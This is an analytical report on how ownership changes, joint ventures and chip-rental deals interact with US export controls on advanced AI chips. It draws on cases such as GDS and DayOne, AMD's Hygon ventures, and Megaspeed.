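A data center operator has to pay for land, buildings and power connections before its customers pay much rent, so a fast-growing one spends more than it earns. GDS spent 4.3 billion yuan on expansion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice its operating cash flow of 2 billion yuan, according to MarketBeat's *GDS Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. GDS expected to end the year with net debt of 32 billion yuan (about $4.8 billion).

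Operators fill the gap by borrowing, issuing shares and selling buildings they have finished. GDS (2026) reported that it raised $685 million in early 2026 by selling part of its stake in another company and issuing preferred shares that investors can convert into ordinary ones. VNET (2026), a competitor in Beijing, announced that new strategic investors had completed their investment in September and that it had set up a joint fund to pay for future projects. Both companies now build mainly in China, but an operator in Malaysia has to cover the same kinds of costs.

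Selling a building can separate its owner from its operator. In March 2025 GDS agreed to sell the companies that held several data centers to an investment vehicle. Chinese institutions led by the insurer China Life put up 70% of the vehicle's money, and GDS put up the other 30% and kept the right to operate the sites. GDS went from sole owner to minority investor, though a customer there might not have noticed any difference.

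If BIS required a new license after every ownership change, it would receive many applications prompted by ordinary fundraising. But a rule that ignored fundraising would miss some of the industry's largest ownership changes.

### What one new share can do

Suppose the suspended Affiliates Rule is back in force and a company on the Entity List owns 50 of DataCo's 100 shares. DataCo then issues one new share to an outside investor:

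- Before: 50 ÷ 100 = 50%, so the rule covers DataCo.
- After: 50 ÷ 101 = 49.5%, so the rule doesn't cover DataCo.

The listed company hasn't sold any shares, and its influence is almost the same. With 50 of 100 votes, it could block any decision but couldn't pass one alone. The other shareholders now have 51 votes to its 50, so they can defeat it if they all vote against it. If the holders of two of those 51 shares don't vote, the listed company wins 50 to 49. In Singapore and Malaysia, the most important decisions, such as changing the company's constitution, need a three-quarters majority, so the listed company can still block those by itself.

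If the investor holds the share on behalf of the listed company, the listed company still owns 51 of the 101 shares indirectly, and DataCo remains covered. If the investor is independent but has agreed to sell the share back for a dollar on request, it's less clear whether the listed company owns it yet. A seller who knew of that agreement would have good reason to suspect that the investor is a front for the listed company.

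The effect is larger when the new share is issued higher in the ownership chain. If DataCo were the parent of 20 data center companies, that one share could release all 20 as well.

An owner's percentage can also rise without that owner buying shares. If a listed company has 48 of DataCo's 100 shares and DataCo buys back and cancels four shares from other shareholders, the listed company then has 48 of 96, or 50%, which brings DataCo under the rule. A seller that rechecks only when a listed owner buys more shares would miss the change.

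Even an owner's current percentage can depend on how convertible shares are counted. Investors in young companies often buy preferred shares that they can later exchange for ordinary ones. A company can therefore truthfully calculate an owner's percentage from ordinary shares alone or as if every preferred share had already been converted. If the percentage is close to the 50% threshold, the seller should ask which method the company used.

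### Finance, separation or concealment?

A fall in the Chinese owner's stake from 50% to 49.5% could have at least three motives. DataCo may need money. The owner may be giving up control to satisfy regulators, customers or American investors. Or it may want to keep control while appearing to give it up.

Timing doesn't separate these motives very well. A change made a week before a new rule takes effect looks suspicious, but an owner who wants to comply also has to act before then. The size of the remaining stake isn't decisive either, since an investor with 35% and no board seats may have less power than one with 5% and a veto.

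It is more useful to find out where the money came from and what rights the old owner kept. An independent buyer normally pays a realistic price with its own money and wants a say in running the business. If the old owner lent the buyer the purchase price, can take the shares back, or still approves the budget, the sale has probably changed little. Public disclosure is also evidence, but weaker. Someone who wants to hide a stake is unlikely to describe it to a stock exchange, but a company can publish its shareholdings accurately and leave out side agreements that matter.

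A sanctions case shows how hard a change in ownership can be to judge. In March 2022 the Russian billionaire Andrey Melnichenko was replaced by his wife, Aleksandra, as beneficiary of a trust that held the fertilizer producer EuroChem. The European Union put him on its sanctions list the next day. The trust still held the company, so the important change was in who stood to benefit from it. A transfer to a spouse one day before sanctions looks like an attempt to keep the business in the family, but it may still have been legally valid. The EU responded three months later by sanctioning her as well.

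### How GDS gave up control of DayOne

The best-documented separation in this industry is DayOne's from GDS, which has its head office in Shanghai. DayOne, a Singapore-based operator that builds data centers mostly in Southeast Asia, began as GDS's international business. GDS set up the business in May 2022 and still owned all of it when GDS (2024) announced the first outside investment in March 2024.

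| Date | Event | GDS's stake |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Investors agree to put in $587 million, later raised to $672 million | 100% before the deal |
| October 2024 | Investors agree to put in another $1.0 billion | 37.6% expected afterwards |
| December 31, 2024 | The second round closes at $1.2 billion | Falls from 52.7% to 35.6% |
| January 2026 | DayOne agrees to buy back $385 million of its shares from GDS | About 24% expected afterwards |
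| October 2026 | DayOne files to list its shares in New York | 19.4% |

GDS sold no shares in 2024, but it chose not to use its right to buy enough of DayOne's new shares to keep its percentage. GDS (2024) explained in October that it would also lose the right to appoint most of DayOne's directors. GDS expected to keep 37.6%, but the funding round grew by $200 million before it closed, and GDS ended up with two percentage points less. An applicant who had used the October figure in a license application would have needed to correct it by January 1.

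The headquarters test probably also applied differently to DayOne from December 31, 2024. Until then, GDS had a majority stake and included DayOne in its accounts as a subsidiary. A US seller would have had trouble arguing that DayOne had no parent in Shanghai, except perhaps by citing GDS's registration in the Cayman Islands. From December 31, GDS had just over a third of DayOne and no majority on its board. On most readings of the test, GDS was no longer the parent, so DayOne could probably buy advanced chips without the license it would have needed the day before.

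Most of the later decline in GDS's stake also came from new shares. In January 2026 GDS (2026) valued its remaining stake after the buyback at over $2.2 billion, so it had sold only about 15% of its holding. Caillavet (2026), in *Data Centre Operator DayOne Buying Back $385M in Shares From GDS*, estimated that GDS would be left with 24%. DayOne kept raising money, and its third round had reached $4.5 billion by June. DayOne named the American investment firm Coatue and the Asian firm Hillhouse as its two largest shareholders. GDS was the third largest, with 19.4%, by the time DayOne filed for its listing, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*.

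There is good evidence that GDS really gave up control of DayOne. Outside investors put more than $6 billion into DayOne, and investors on that scale don't usually leave the old parent in charge. The buyback price also matched what new investors were paying, so GDS apparently didn't sell its shares cheaply to a friendly buyer. Reuters (2025) quotes DayOne as saying it is outside GDS's corporate structure and has its own board and management.

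GDS kept some ties to DayOne. In October 2024 William Huang was chairman of both companies and chief executive of GDS. GDS's 2024 annual report says GDS could, under certain conditions, start the process of listing DayOne on a stock exchange. These ties give GDS some influence, but much less than a majority of the directors would.

GDS's motive for the separation is harder to establish. GDS said it wanted DayOne to become independent "in order to optimize performance". An analyst quoted by Mingtiandi, a property news site, emphasized new money for growth abroad and heavier competition and regulation at home. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* calls the separation a "Singapore flip", a common term for moving a company's legal home to Singapore to attract foreign investors. US export rules may well have been among the reasons, since a Chinese parent makes it harder to bring advanced chips into a data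 center. But GDS would have needed a lot of outside money for DayOne anyway, and either motive would have led it to do much the same thing.

DayOne's owners may matter less for chip controls than its tenants do. DayOne mainly provides space, power and cooling, and customers of such businesses usually bring their own servers. One customer, an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform, accounted for 69.2% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. The US Department of War has designated two of DayOne's customers as Chinese military companies. That designation doesn't by itself require an export license, but a seller shipping chips to a DayOne building would need to know which tenant they were for, even if DayOne separated completely from GDS.

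If DayOne completes its listing, its ownership will be easier for outsiders to follow, because US rules generally require investors with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their holdings. Its shares will also trade every business day, so a rule that treated each trade as a change of owner would be unworkable.

### En+ and Rusal

The US government has once before negotiated in detail over how far an unwanted owner had to withdraw. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska, the holding company En+, of which he owned about 70%, and Rusal, the large aluminum producer that En+ controlled. It lifted the sanctions on the companies, but not on Deripaska, on January 27, 2019, after a restructuring cut his stake in En+ to about 45%.

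The restructuring combined several of the events described above. En+ issued new shares to the commodity trader Glencore in exchange for Glencore's stake in Rusal, which diluted Deripaska's stake in En+. The Russian state bank VTB took En+ shares that Deripaska had pledged as security for debts. He also donated some shares to a charitable foundation.

The Treasury required more than cutting Deripaska's stake below 50%. He had to accept a 35% limit on his votes, however many shares he owned. Independent directors had to fill most of the seats on the En+ board, and independent trustees received the votes on shares held by some other owners, including VTB. The companies also agreed to continuing audits and regular reports to the Treasury, and the Treasury could put them back on the sanctions list if they broke the terms.

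Many members of Congress still thought the Treasury had been too lenient. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, but opponents in the Senate got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. The New York Times then reported on a confidential document showing that Deripaska and people or organizations close to him would together still own most of En+. The Treasury could answer that he couldn't direct how trustees voted those shares. The critics had a point about the money, because his associates could still collect dividends, but the voting limits addressed control more directly than a lower ownership percentage would have.

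The Treasury could demand all this because it had listed En+ and Rusal by name, and they needed its approval to be removed. An unlisted subsidiary covered by the Affiliates Rule could leave the rule's scope once its listed owner's stake fell to 49.5%, without having to ask BIS, change its board or agree to any reporting. To impose terms like those for En+, BIS would have to put the subsidiary on the Entity List by name or attach conditions to a license.

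En+ is only a partial model for a data center company. Rusal was so important to the world's aluminum supply that sanctions on it disrupted the market, which gave the Treasury strong reasons to spend months on one settlement. BIS couldn't do that for every company that buys a few thousand chips.

### Do owners aim for 49%?

Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory chips, is a real example very close to the 50% line. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022. On September 5, 2025, it set up a new company in Wuhan with registered capital of 20.72 billion yuan, or nearly $3 billion. TrendForce's *China’s YMTC Launches $3B Wuhan Phase III Venture, Signaling NAND Expansion Ambitions* (2025) reports that Yangtze Memory held 50.2% of the new company and a state-owned investor held the rest. EEFocus' *Yangtze Memory Breaks Ground on Phase-III Project* puts Yangtze Memory's share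 at 50.19%, based on company register data.

The Affiliates Rule took effect 24 days later. Because Yangtze Memory owned 50.19% of the venture, the rule covered the venture for the six weeks it was in force, and will cover it again if the rule returns and the ownership hasn't changed. If another unlisted investor put in 100 million yuan on the same terms, about half a percent of the venture's capital, Yangtze Memory's stake would fall to about 49.95%, below the rule's 50% threshold.

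A slight majority like Yangtze Memory's 50.19% is a normal way to keep control of a venture while someone else pays for almost half of it, and it usually lets the majority owner include the venture in its accounts. Yangtze Memory evidently didn't choose the figure to escape a 50% rule, since it is above 50%. GDS similarly owns 51% of some joint ventures, and GIC, a Singapore state investment fund, owns the other 49%. The status of Yangtze Memory's venture under the rule could matter a great deal to an ordinary factory supplier. It would matter less for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because the factory is in China, where US controls on those goods already apply to unlisted companies too.

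A company can have powerful owners and no declared controller, as Yangtze Memory's parent group shows. Caixin Global (2025) reported in September 2025 that the group had become a joint-stock company to prepare for selling shares to the public. Its prospectus lists four shareholders with more than 10% each, according to HK01's *中國存儲雙雄｜長江存儲IPO獲受理 擬融資330億元*. Together they hold about 75%, and their money comes from provincial and city authorities and two national chip funds. Because none of the four has 30%, the group states that it has no controlling shareholder. That may be correct for each of them separately, but it would be a poor guide to whether the Chinese state can influence the group.

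No published study appears to measure how often listed companies reduce their stakes to just below 50% to avoid US restrictions. A researcher could compare the number of stakes between 45% and 50% with the number just above 50%, before and after BIS announced the rule. A cluster at 49% that appeared only afterwards would suggest that owners were responding to the rule. The comparison with earlier years is essential because companies have many other reasons to divide a business almost in half, as the GDS and Yangtze Memory ventures show.

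The rule was in force for only six weeks, which was too short to produce much data, since even a simple share issue can take longer than that to negotiate. The suspension may be more informative. Companies have known in advance when the rule was due back, so researchers could look for clusters of small share issues and transfers in the weeks before November 10, 2026, and January 10, 2027. Clusters could show that some owners had adjusted openly to the rule, but researchers would miss owners who used nominees, because their stakes wouldn't appear in the data. Finding no clusters therefore wouldn't show that nobody had avoided the rule.

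## How can a joint venture give a restricted party access to chips?

A joint venture is a company that two or more independent businesses own together and run under a contract called a shareholders' agreement. The contract can give a partner powers and computing time far out of proportion to its shares, so a restricted party with a minority stake may be able to use most of the venture's chips. Outsiders can often look up the shares in a company register but can rarely see the contract.

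### Why companies share ownership

Companies form most joint ventures for reasons unrelated to export controls. A data center needs land, a power connection, permits, money and customers, and few companies can supply all of them. A Malaysian landowner may have a good site next to a substation but no experience with AI servers, while a foreign cloud company has the experience but would wait years for a site of its own. Partners also want to share the cost, since a single rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers can cost about $3 million.

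Companies also commonly form joint ventures to gain access to a market. The American chipmaker AMD's venture in China was described by bit-tech (2019) as a chance to break into a potentially lucrative market.

Sometimes the law requires a local partner. For decades the United Arab Emirates required Emiratis to hold at least 51% of most companies outside its free zones, and it dropped the requirement for most businesses in 2021. Many foreign owners complied by finding a local sponsor who held 51% on paper and collected a fixed annual fee, while the foreign owner held 49%, kept the profits and made the decisions. A 51/49 split in an older UAE company may be left over from this law, so a chip seller can infer very little from it about who runs the business.

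### How a 30% partner can become the main user

Suppose three partners build a $200 million data center in Malaysia with 4,000 H100s. A local landowner owns 40% of the shares, an infrastructure fund owns 30%, and a Chinese AI company that isn't on any US list owns the other 30%. The partners pay $50 million for their shares, including $15 million from the Chinese company. The Chinese company also lends the venture $100 million, and a bank lends the last $50 million. The Chinese company has supplied $115 million of the $200 million, or about 58%, but the shareholder list shows only its 30% stake.

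The Chinese company also signs a contract that reserves 80% of the computing capacity for itself for five years. Contracts like this are normal, because banks are more willing to lend to a data center that already has a large customer. But the Chinese company now uses 3,200 of the 4,000 chips, even though it owns only 30% of the shares.

A restricted party with a minority stake may also have considerable power over the rest of the business. Minority partners nearly always get some vetoes. A veto over closing the company or issuing new shares mostly protects the partner's investment, but a veto over the annual budget, the business plan or the choice of chief executive gives the partner much more power, because the other owners can't run the business without its consent. The European Commission makes roughly this distinction when it decides whether a merger gives a company joint control of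 another.

The number of board seats can also understate the Chinese company's control. The company might appoint only two of seven directors, but if the board can't meet unless one of them attends, those two can hold up any board decision by staying away.

Who operates the machines in a data center also matters a great deal. The owners may hire one partner to manage the site, or that partner may lend the venture its engineers. The engineers create the user accounts and decide whose work runs first. The other owners have 70% of the votes and could overrule the engineers, but only if they noticed what the engineers were doing.

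None of this changes the result under the suspended Affiliates Rule, which counts only ownership. A compliance officer who finds a budget veto or a large shareholder loan still has to decide how serious a warning sign it is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security gave only shared directors as an example.

The headquarters test may not identify the Chinese company either, because no partner has a majority and BIS may not count a minority owner as a parent.

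The capacity contract brings the Chinese company's role under US rules. The 3,200 chips have a combined TPP of about 51 million, more than four times the November 2026 limit on computing power for Chinese and other restricted companies. A seller who knows about the contract therefore needs a license because of it, in addition to the license now generally needed to send chips to Malaysia.

But BIS is stricter about Chinese parents than Chinese customers. It reviews applications under the new limit case by case, according to Legal 500, whereas it presumes it will refuse chips for a company with a parent in China. A Chinese company using the same 3,200 chips would thus face a stricter policy as the venture's parent than as its main customer, which is hard to justify if the aim is to limit who can use the chips.

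### A venture that is 51% Gulf-owned

Suppose an investment company in Abu Dhabi owns 51% of a different venture, and a cloud company in Shenzhen owns the other 49%. Neither company is on a US list. The venture has its office in Abu Dhabi and wants advanced chips for a data center there.

Chips for the UAE need a license because of their destination, unless the transaction involves only companies that BIS has approved in advance, as Holland & Knight explains. Ownership then affects whether BIS grants the license. If the venture built the same data center in Japan, where most buyers don't need a license, its ownership could determine whether the seller had to apply at all.

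**Where is the venture headquartered?** Its registered address and office are in Abu Dhabi, and the seller can reasonably treat that as its headquarters if the managers there make the decisions. If they send every large purchase and hiring decision to Shenzhen for approval, BIS could argue that the real headquarters is in Shenzhen. BIS hasn't defined "headquarters", so the seller can't be sure which city counts.

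**Who is its ultimate parent?** If a parent is a majority owner, it is the Abu Dhabi company or the company at the top of that company's group. The answer depends on the shareholders' agreement if a parent is instead whoever controls the venture. The Shenzhen company could then be the parent with 49% if the agreement lets it appoint most of the directors.

The venture may also have no parent. If the two partners must agree on every important decision, accountants would normally say they have joint control and neither is the parent. The venture would then head its own group, and only its own headquarters would matter. A strong veto for the Shenzhen company could therefore leave the venture with neither a Gulf parent nor a Chinese one.

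If the Shenzhen company bought another 2% of the joint venture, it would own 51% and the Abu Dhabi company would own 49%. The table also includes 50%, because the results of the two ownership tests change at slightly different percentages.

| | Shenzhen company has 49% | It has 50% | It has 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test, if a parent is a majority owner | The parent is in Abu Dhabi | The venture has no parent | The parent is in China, so advanced chips need a license anywhere |
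| Headquarters test, if a parent is whoever has control | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Probably a Chinese parent, unless the agreement gives control to the Abu Dhabi company |
| Affiliates Rule, if it were in force and the Shenzhen company were listed | Not covered, but a warning sign | Covered | Covered |
| November 2026 limit on computing power | Depends on who uses the chips | Depends on who uses the chips | Depends on who uses the chips, though the venture's own use may now count |

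The effect of the 2% purchase depends on how the venture's owners already share control. If they decide everything by a simple majority, the Shenzhen company goes from losing every disputed vote to winning every one. If it could already choose the chief executive and veto the budget, it gains little. In either case, BIS would presume that it should refuse the next shipment, at least if it treats the majority owner as the parent.

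The date of the purchase is also open to argument if the Shenzhen company has an option to buy the 2% later at an agreed price. Accounting standards can count an option as voting power before the holder uses it, if the holder could do so in time to affect important decisions. BIS's guidance on the headquarters test doesn't mention options. A seller who saw only the shareholder list would find a Gulf majority, even though the Shenzhen company could take over at any time.

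I think the control reading fits the purpose of the headquarters test better, because a majority stake is a poor guide to who will decide how a joint venture uses its chips. But the seller has to apply the test before shipping, and under that reading it would need to see a contract that the partners may refuse to share. BIS could reduce the problem by saying which rights make a minority partner a parent.

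### AMD's two ventures in China

The best-known American example of a joint venture with split ownership involved processor designs, not purchased AI chips. In April 2016 AMD announced that it would license its processor technology to a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC). Fortune (2016) described THATIC as an investment unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organization. The license was worth $293 million to AMD, plus royalties.

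The venture consisted of two companies with opposite majorities, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* shows:

- AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics, or HMC, and its Chinese partner owned 49%.
- AMD owned 30% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, or Hygon, and its Chinese partner owned 70%.

Hygon designed server processors, and HMC worked on producing them. AMD had a majority stake in one company and THATIC had a majority stake in the other, but it took both companies to make a working processor.

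Although AMD owned 51% of HMC, it concluded that it lacked control. In its annual report for 2016, AMD didn't treat either company as a subsidiary, because it couldn't direct their most important activities on its own. A reader who saw only the 51% would have thought AMD was the parent.

AMD licensed the joint venture designs based on Zen, the architecture of its first Epyc server processors. Hygon used them to make a processor called Dhyana, which TechPowerUp thought looked like a copy of Epyc. On June 4, 2019, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed that AMD wasn't licensing any more designs to the venture. The venture therefore didn't get Zen 2, the next generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019).

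Less than three weeks later, on June 24, BIS put THATIC, HMC and Hygon on the Entity List, along with Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, and a computing institute that belonged to the Chinese military. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) gives ownership as the main reason for listing the three venture companies. BIS identified Sugon as the majority owner of THATIC, which had stakes in HMC and Hygon, and Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. From then on, supplying any of the five with items subject to the EAR required a license, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

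BIS did not accuse AMD of breaking any rule, and it didn't mention AMD's stakes in the notice. Having an American majority owner did not keep HMC off the list.

**The dispute about AMD's conduct.** Three days after the listing, the Wall Street Journal reported that AMD had arranged the ventures in a way that let it sidestep US regulation. According to TechNode (2019), the newspaper also reported that AMD had removed features, such as encryption, that would clearly have brought the processors under export controls.

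AMD rejected this the next day. It said it had briefed the Commerce and Defense Departments and other agencies from 2015 onward, before forming the ventures, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. It had received no objections from any agency, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. AMD also denied sharing its high-performance chips (Fortune, 2019). The Journal stood by its report, which it based on company and government filings and interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, executives and lawyers.

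Much of both accounts could be true. If AMD removed the controlled features, Commerce could correctly have told it that the remaining technology needed no license. That answer would depend on what the technology could do, while BIS based the 2019 listing on who owned the companies that received it. AMD's claim about performance is less convincing, because the designs came from the same generation as its own server processors and Sugon used the resulting chips in supercomputers.

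If the Affiliates Rule had been in force in 2019 and BIS had listed only Sugon, the rule would have covered THATIC and, through it, Hygon. It would apparently not have covered HMC, because THATIC held only 49% of it, so BIS would still have had to list HMC by name.

HMC was in China, so a seller of advanced AI chips today could identify it as restricted from its address. The split would matter more in a country such as Malaysia. A Malaysian data center with a 51% American owner and a 49% Chinese one could claim the new exemption for companies with a US ultimate parent, if a majority is enough to make the American company the parent. The seller's monthly reports to BIS would include the American parent's name but not the Chinese partner's vetoes. The limit on computing power for Chinese companies would still apply.

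### What became of Hygon

The listing stopped the ventures from getting new American technology without a license, but Hygon's engineers kept what they already had. Hygon continued developing processors from the Zen designs and began selling AI accelerators. THATIC, which by then had also taken the Hygon name, went public in Shanghai in August 2022 and raised about 10.8 billion yuan. Its 2024 revenue was about 9.2 billion yuan. In 2025 it planned to merge with Sugon, but the two companies dropped the plan that December.

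After the share sale, Sugon was still the largest shareholder, with about 28%, and the company said that nobody controlled it. A stake that size would not have been enough to restrict the company under a rule based only on percentages. The company remained restricted because BIS had put it on the Entity List by name.

A venture that buys AI chips would be easier to restrict than Hygon was. Engineers can copy and improve a design for years, but a data center has only the chips it has received and needs newer ones to keep up. Refusing further shipments would therefore hurt a data center more, even if it kept using the chips it had.

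### Access without any shares

A Chinese company can become a data center's main user without owning any of it. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips were in 32 server racks that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer. The chips stayed in Indonesia, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

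Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, sold the racks. According to Fudzilla's summary of the Journal's report, Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer. If that is right, INF Tech was the reason for the purchase, even though it neither bought the racks nor owned any part of Indosat.

Indosat's majority owner is a joint venture. After a merger in January 2022, Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong each had about half of a holding company that owned roughly 66% of Indosat. This is close to the hypothetical Gulf and Chinese venture, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Ooredoo included Indosat in its accounts as a subsidiary, which is good evidence that Indosat's ultimate parent was in Qatar. But a seller could not have learned anything about INF Tech from either partner's stake.

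Aivres is another company whose ownership is hard to classify. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owned a third of Aivres's parent. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur and quotes an analyst who found that the two shared servers, employees and offices in the United States. The United States added several Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List in 2025, but not Aivres. The Affiliates Rule wouldn't cover Aivres whatever share Inspur owned, because the rule applies only to foreign companies. From April 2024 through February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia.

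Lawyers considered INF Tech's access completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS may now disagree, because it maintains that chips already needed a license if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Under that interpretation, this deployment needed a license if INF Tech was using more than half of the site's computing power.

For new shipments there is less doubt, because 2,300 Blackwell chips are far above the November 2026 limit on rented computing power.

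A larger case became public in Japan a few weeks later. Datasection, a company that had moved from marketing services into AI data centers, announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney. It described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's and the Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Asianet Newsable. Datasection owned the chips and rented out the computing power, as Benzinga (2025) reports, and one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion.

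OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) concluded that the arrangement didn't violate the rules then in force, though the arrangement worried US lawmakers. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a report of a later, larger plan, in which ByteDance, TikTok's parent, was working with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aivres was again the supplier, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion.

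Even where renting works well, a Chinese company may still want to buy into a data center, because a tenant's access ends with its contract and the operator may prefer another customer at renewal. A shareholder with vetoes can influence which chips the venture buys next, who else may use them and whether it builds another site. Those rights can last as long as the company does, so officials still need to know about a joint venture partner even if it isn't using many chips yet.

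A perfect ownership register would reveal that partner but not INF Tech or Tencent. It would correctly list every shareholder of Indosat and Datasection, their stakes and the people behind them, but renting chips wouldn't put either customer in it. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's learned about Tencent from a person who had heard of the connection through business dealings in Japan.

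Customer contracts are a better place to look, but they may not name the final customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may now have to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Tencent's reported relationship with Datasection went through a third party, so a seller could have read the main contract without finding Tencent's name.

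## What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some of it went on to China, which Megaspeed denies, and both the United States and Singapore were still investigating the company in November 2026. Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023, but both changes came before the large purchases, which generally didn't need a license, so it isn't a clear case of a buyer whose ownership changed after an approval. It is better evidence of how little a seller can learn about a buyer by checking only its shareholders.

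### Three owners in one year

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). It was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, as The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported.

In March 2023, 7Road sold the subsidiary to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* traced the sale through corporate records. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who joined the subsidiary's board on March 6. The subsidiary took the name Megaspeed International the next day. In 2019, 7Road had made a one-billion-yuan deal to buy a gaming business from Huang and a company she owned.

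That November, Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed the month before, became Megaspeed's third owner. Alice Huang left Megaspeed's board, and Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, joined it. Swiftdata owns all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares. Tan Yong Pong owns all of Swiftdata and is now the only director of both companies. He is unrelated to the invented nominee called Tan in the DataCo examples. The reported filings don't show that he holds the shares for anyone else.

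BIS's headquarters test took effect that month, on November 17. If Huang Le Limited had still been the parent then, a careful seller would have had to ask whether Alice Huang ran it from Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China. If she did, advanced chips for Megaspeed would have needed a license. After Swiftdata took over, the parent was a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner. The new rule may have prompted the transfer, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

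Reporters have found little sign of a business at Swiftdata. In 2025 its registered address led New York Times reporters to an accounting firm, where the staff didn't know how to reach Tan Yong Pong. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registration to a unit in a business complex. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* describes how reporters found a design firm there that had used the unit for over four years. Its co-founder said he didn't know Swiftdata. One possible explanation is that the two firms' shared company secretary used one client's address for the other.

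An empty office matters for the headquarters test, though it doesn't prove that a company has a Chinese owner. A seller who relies on Swiftdata being headquartered in Singapore should be able to say who runs it there. The New York Times used business records and a social media account to place Tan Yong Pong in Shanghai. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the newspaper that most of the firm's directors were based in China and seldom visited, and that most of its clients were Chinese. If a headquarters is where managers make decisions, BIS could argue that chips for Megaspeed needed a license even if the company has no hidden shareholder.

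### What was Alice Huang's position?

Accounts of Alice Huang's role differ partly because some describe her board seat and others describe her job. The filings list her on the board from March to November 2023. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that in June 2025 she was still Megaspeed's chief executive, its chairperson and one of its "key controllers". Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. These accounts are compatible, because a chief executive doesn't have to sit on the board and a person can control a company without owning it.

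Her stake is less certain. The filings support at most eight months of ownership, through Huang Le Limited, and even that is inferred from Huang Le's name and from her joining the board at the time of the sale. Since November 2023, the only owner on record has been Tan Yong Pong, through Swiftdata. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* says she took a controlling stake in 2023 before leaving in August 2025, which readers could easily take to mean that she owned Megaspeed for two years.

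If the ministry took the phrase "key controllers" from Singapore's closed register of controllers, officials had access to information in 2025 that a chip seller didn't. But if the phrase came from the police's own findings, the register may have been no more informative than the public filings.

The police assessed that Alice Huang had given them inaccurate information to downplay her role, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. But in February 2026 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed any offense over Megaspeed's declarations about its servers.

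Her Hong Kong company, VFO, also traded with Megaspeed. Trade records list 90 entries for equipment VFO sold to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, ten for equipment it sold to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, and 13 for equipment that went from the Indonesian subsidiary to VFO. Many of the shipments took place while she was both a VFO director and a senior figure at Megaspeed. In April 2025 she transferred her VFO shares to another British Virgin Islands company, whose ultimate owner is unknown. She resigned as a VFO director on June 23, the day before US officials inspected Megaspeed.

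An accounting professor told The Straits Times that deals of this kind are not necessarily illegal. But they are further evidence that she stayed involved with Megaspeed after leaving its board, and a search of its shareholders would not have revealed the deals.

### What did Nvidia check?

In October 2025 Nvidia told The New York Times that its compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and determined that it was wholly owned and operated by a company headquartered outside China and had "no China shareholders".

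According to the filings, Nvidia was right about the shareholders. Its claim that a company outside China *operated* Megaspeed is harder to accept, given the human resources manager's account and the fact that there was no one to talk to at Swiftdata. Nvidia had addressed only the narrowest form of the headquarters test, which doesn't consider where the director lives, who gives the orders or who supplies the money.

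Nvidia also told the newspaper that October that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but didn't say why. A year later, according to MeriTalk, the Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025. Refusing to sell to a customer under investigation is a sensible precaution and doesn't amount to an accusation. But anyone who read Nvidia's statement would have thought it was still willing to sell to Megaspeed.

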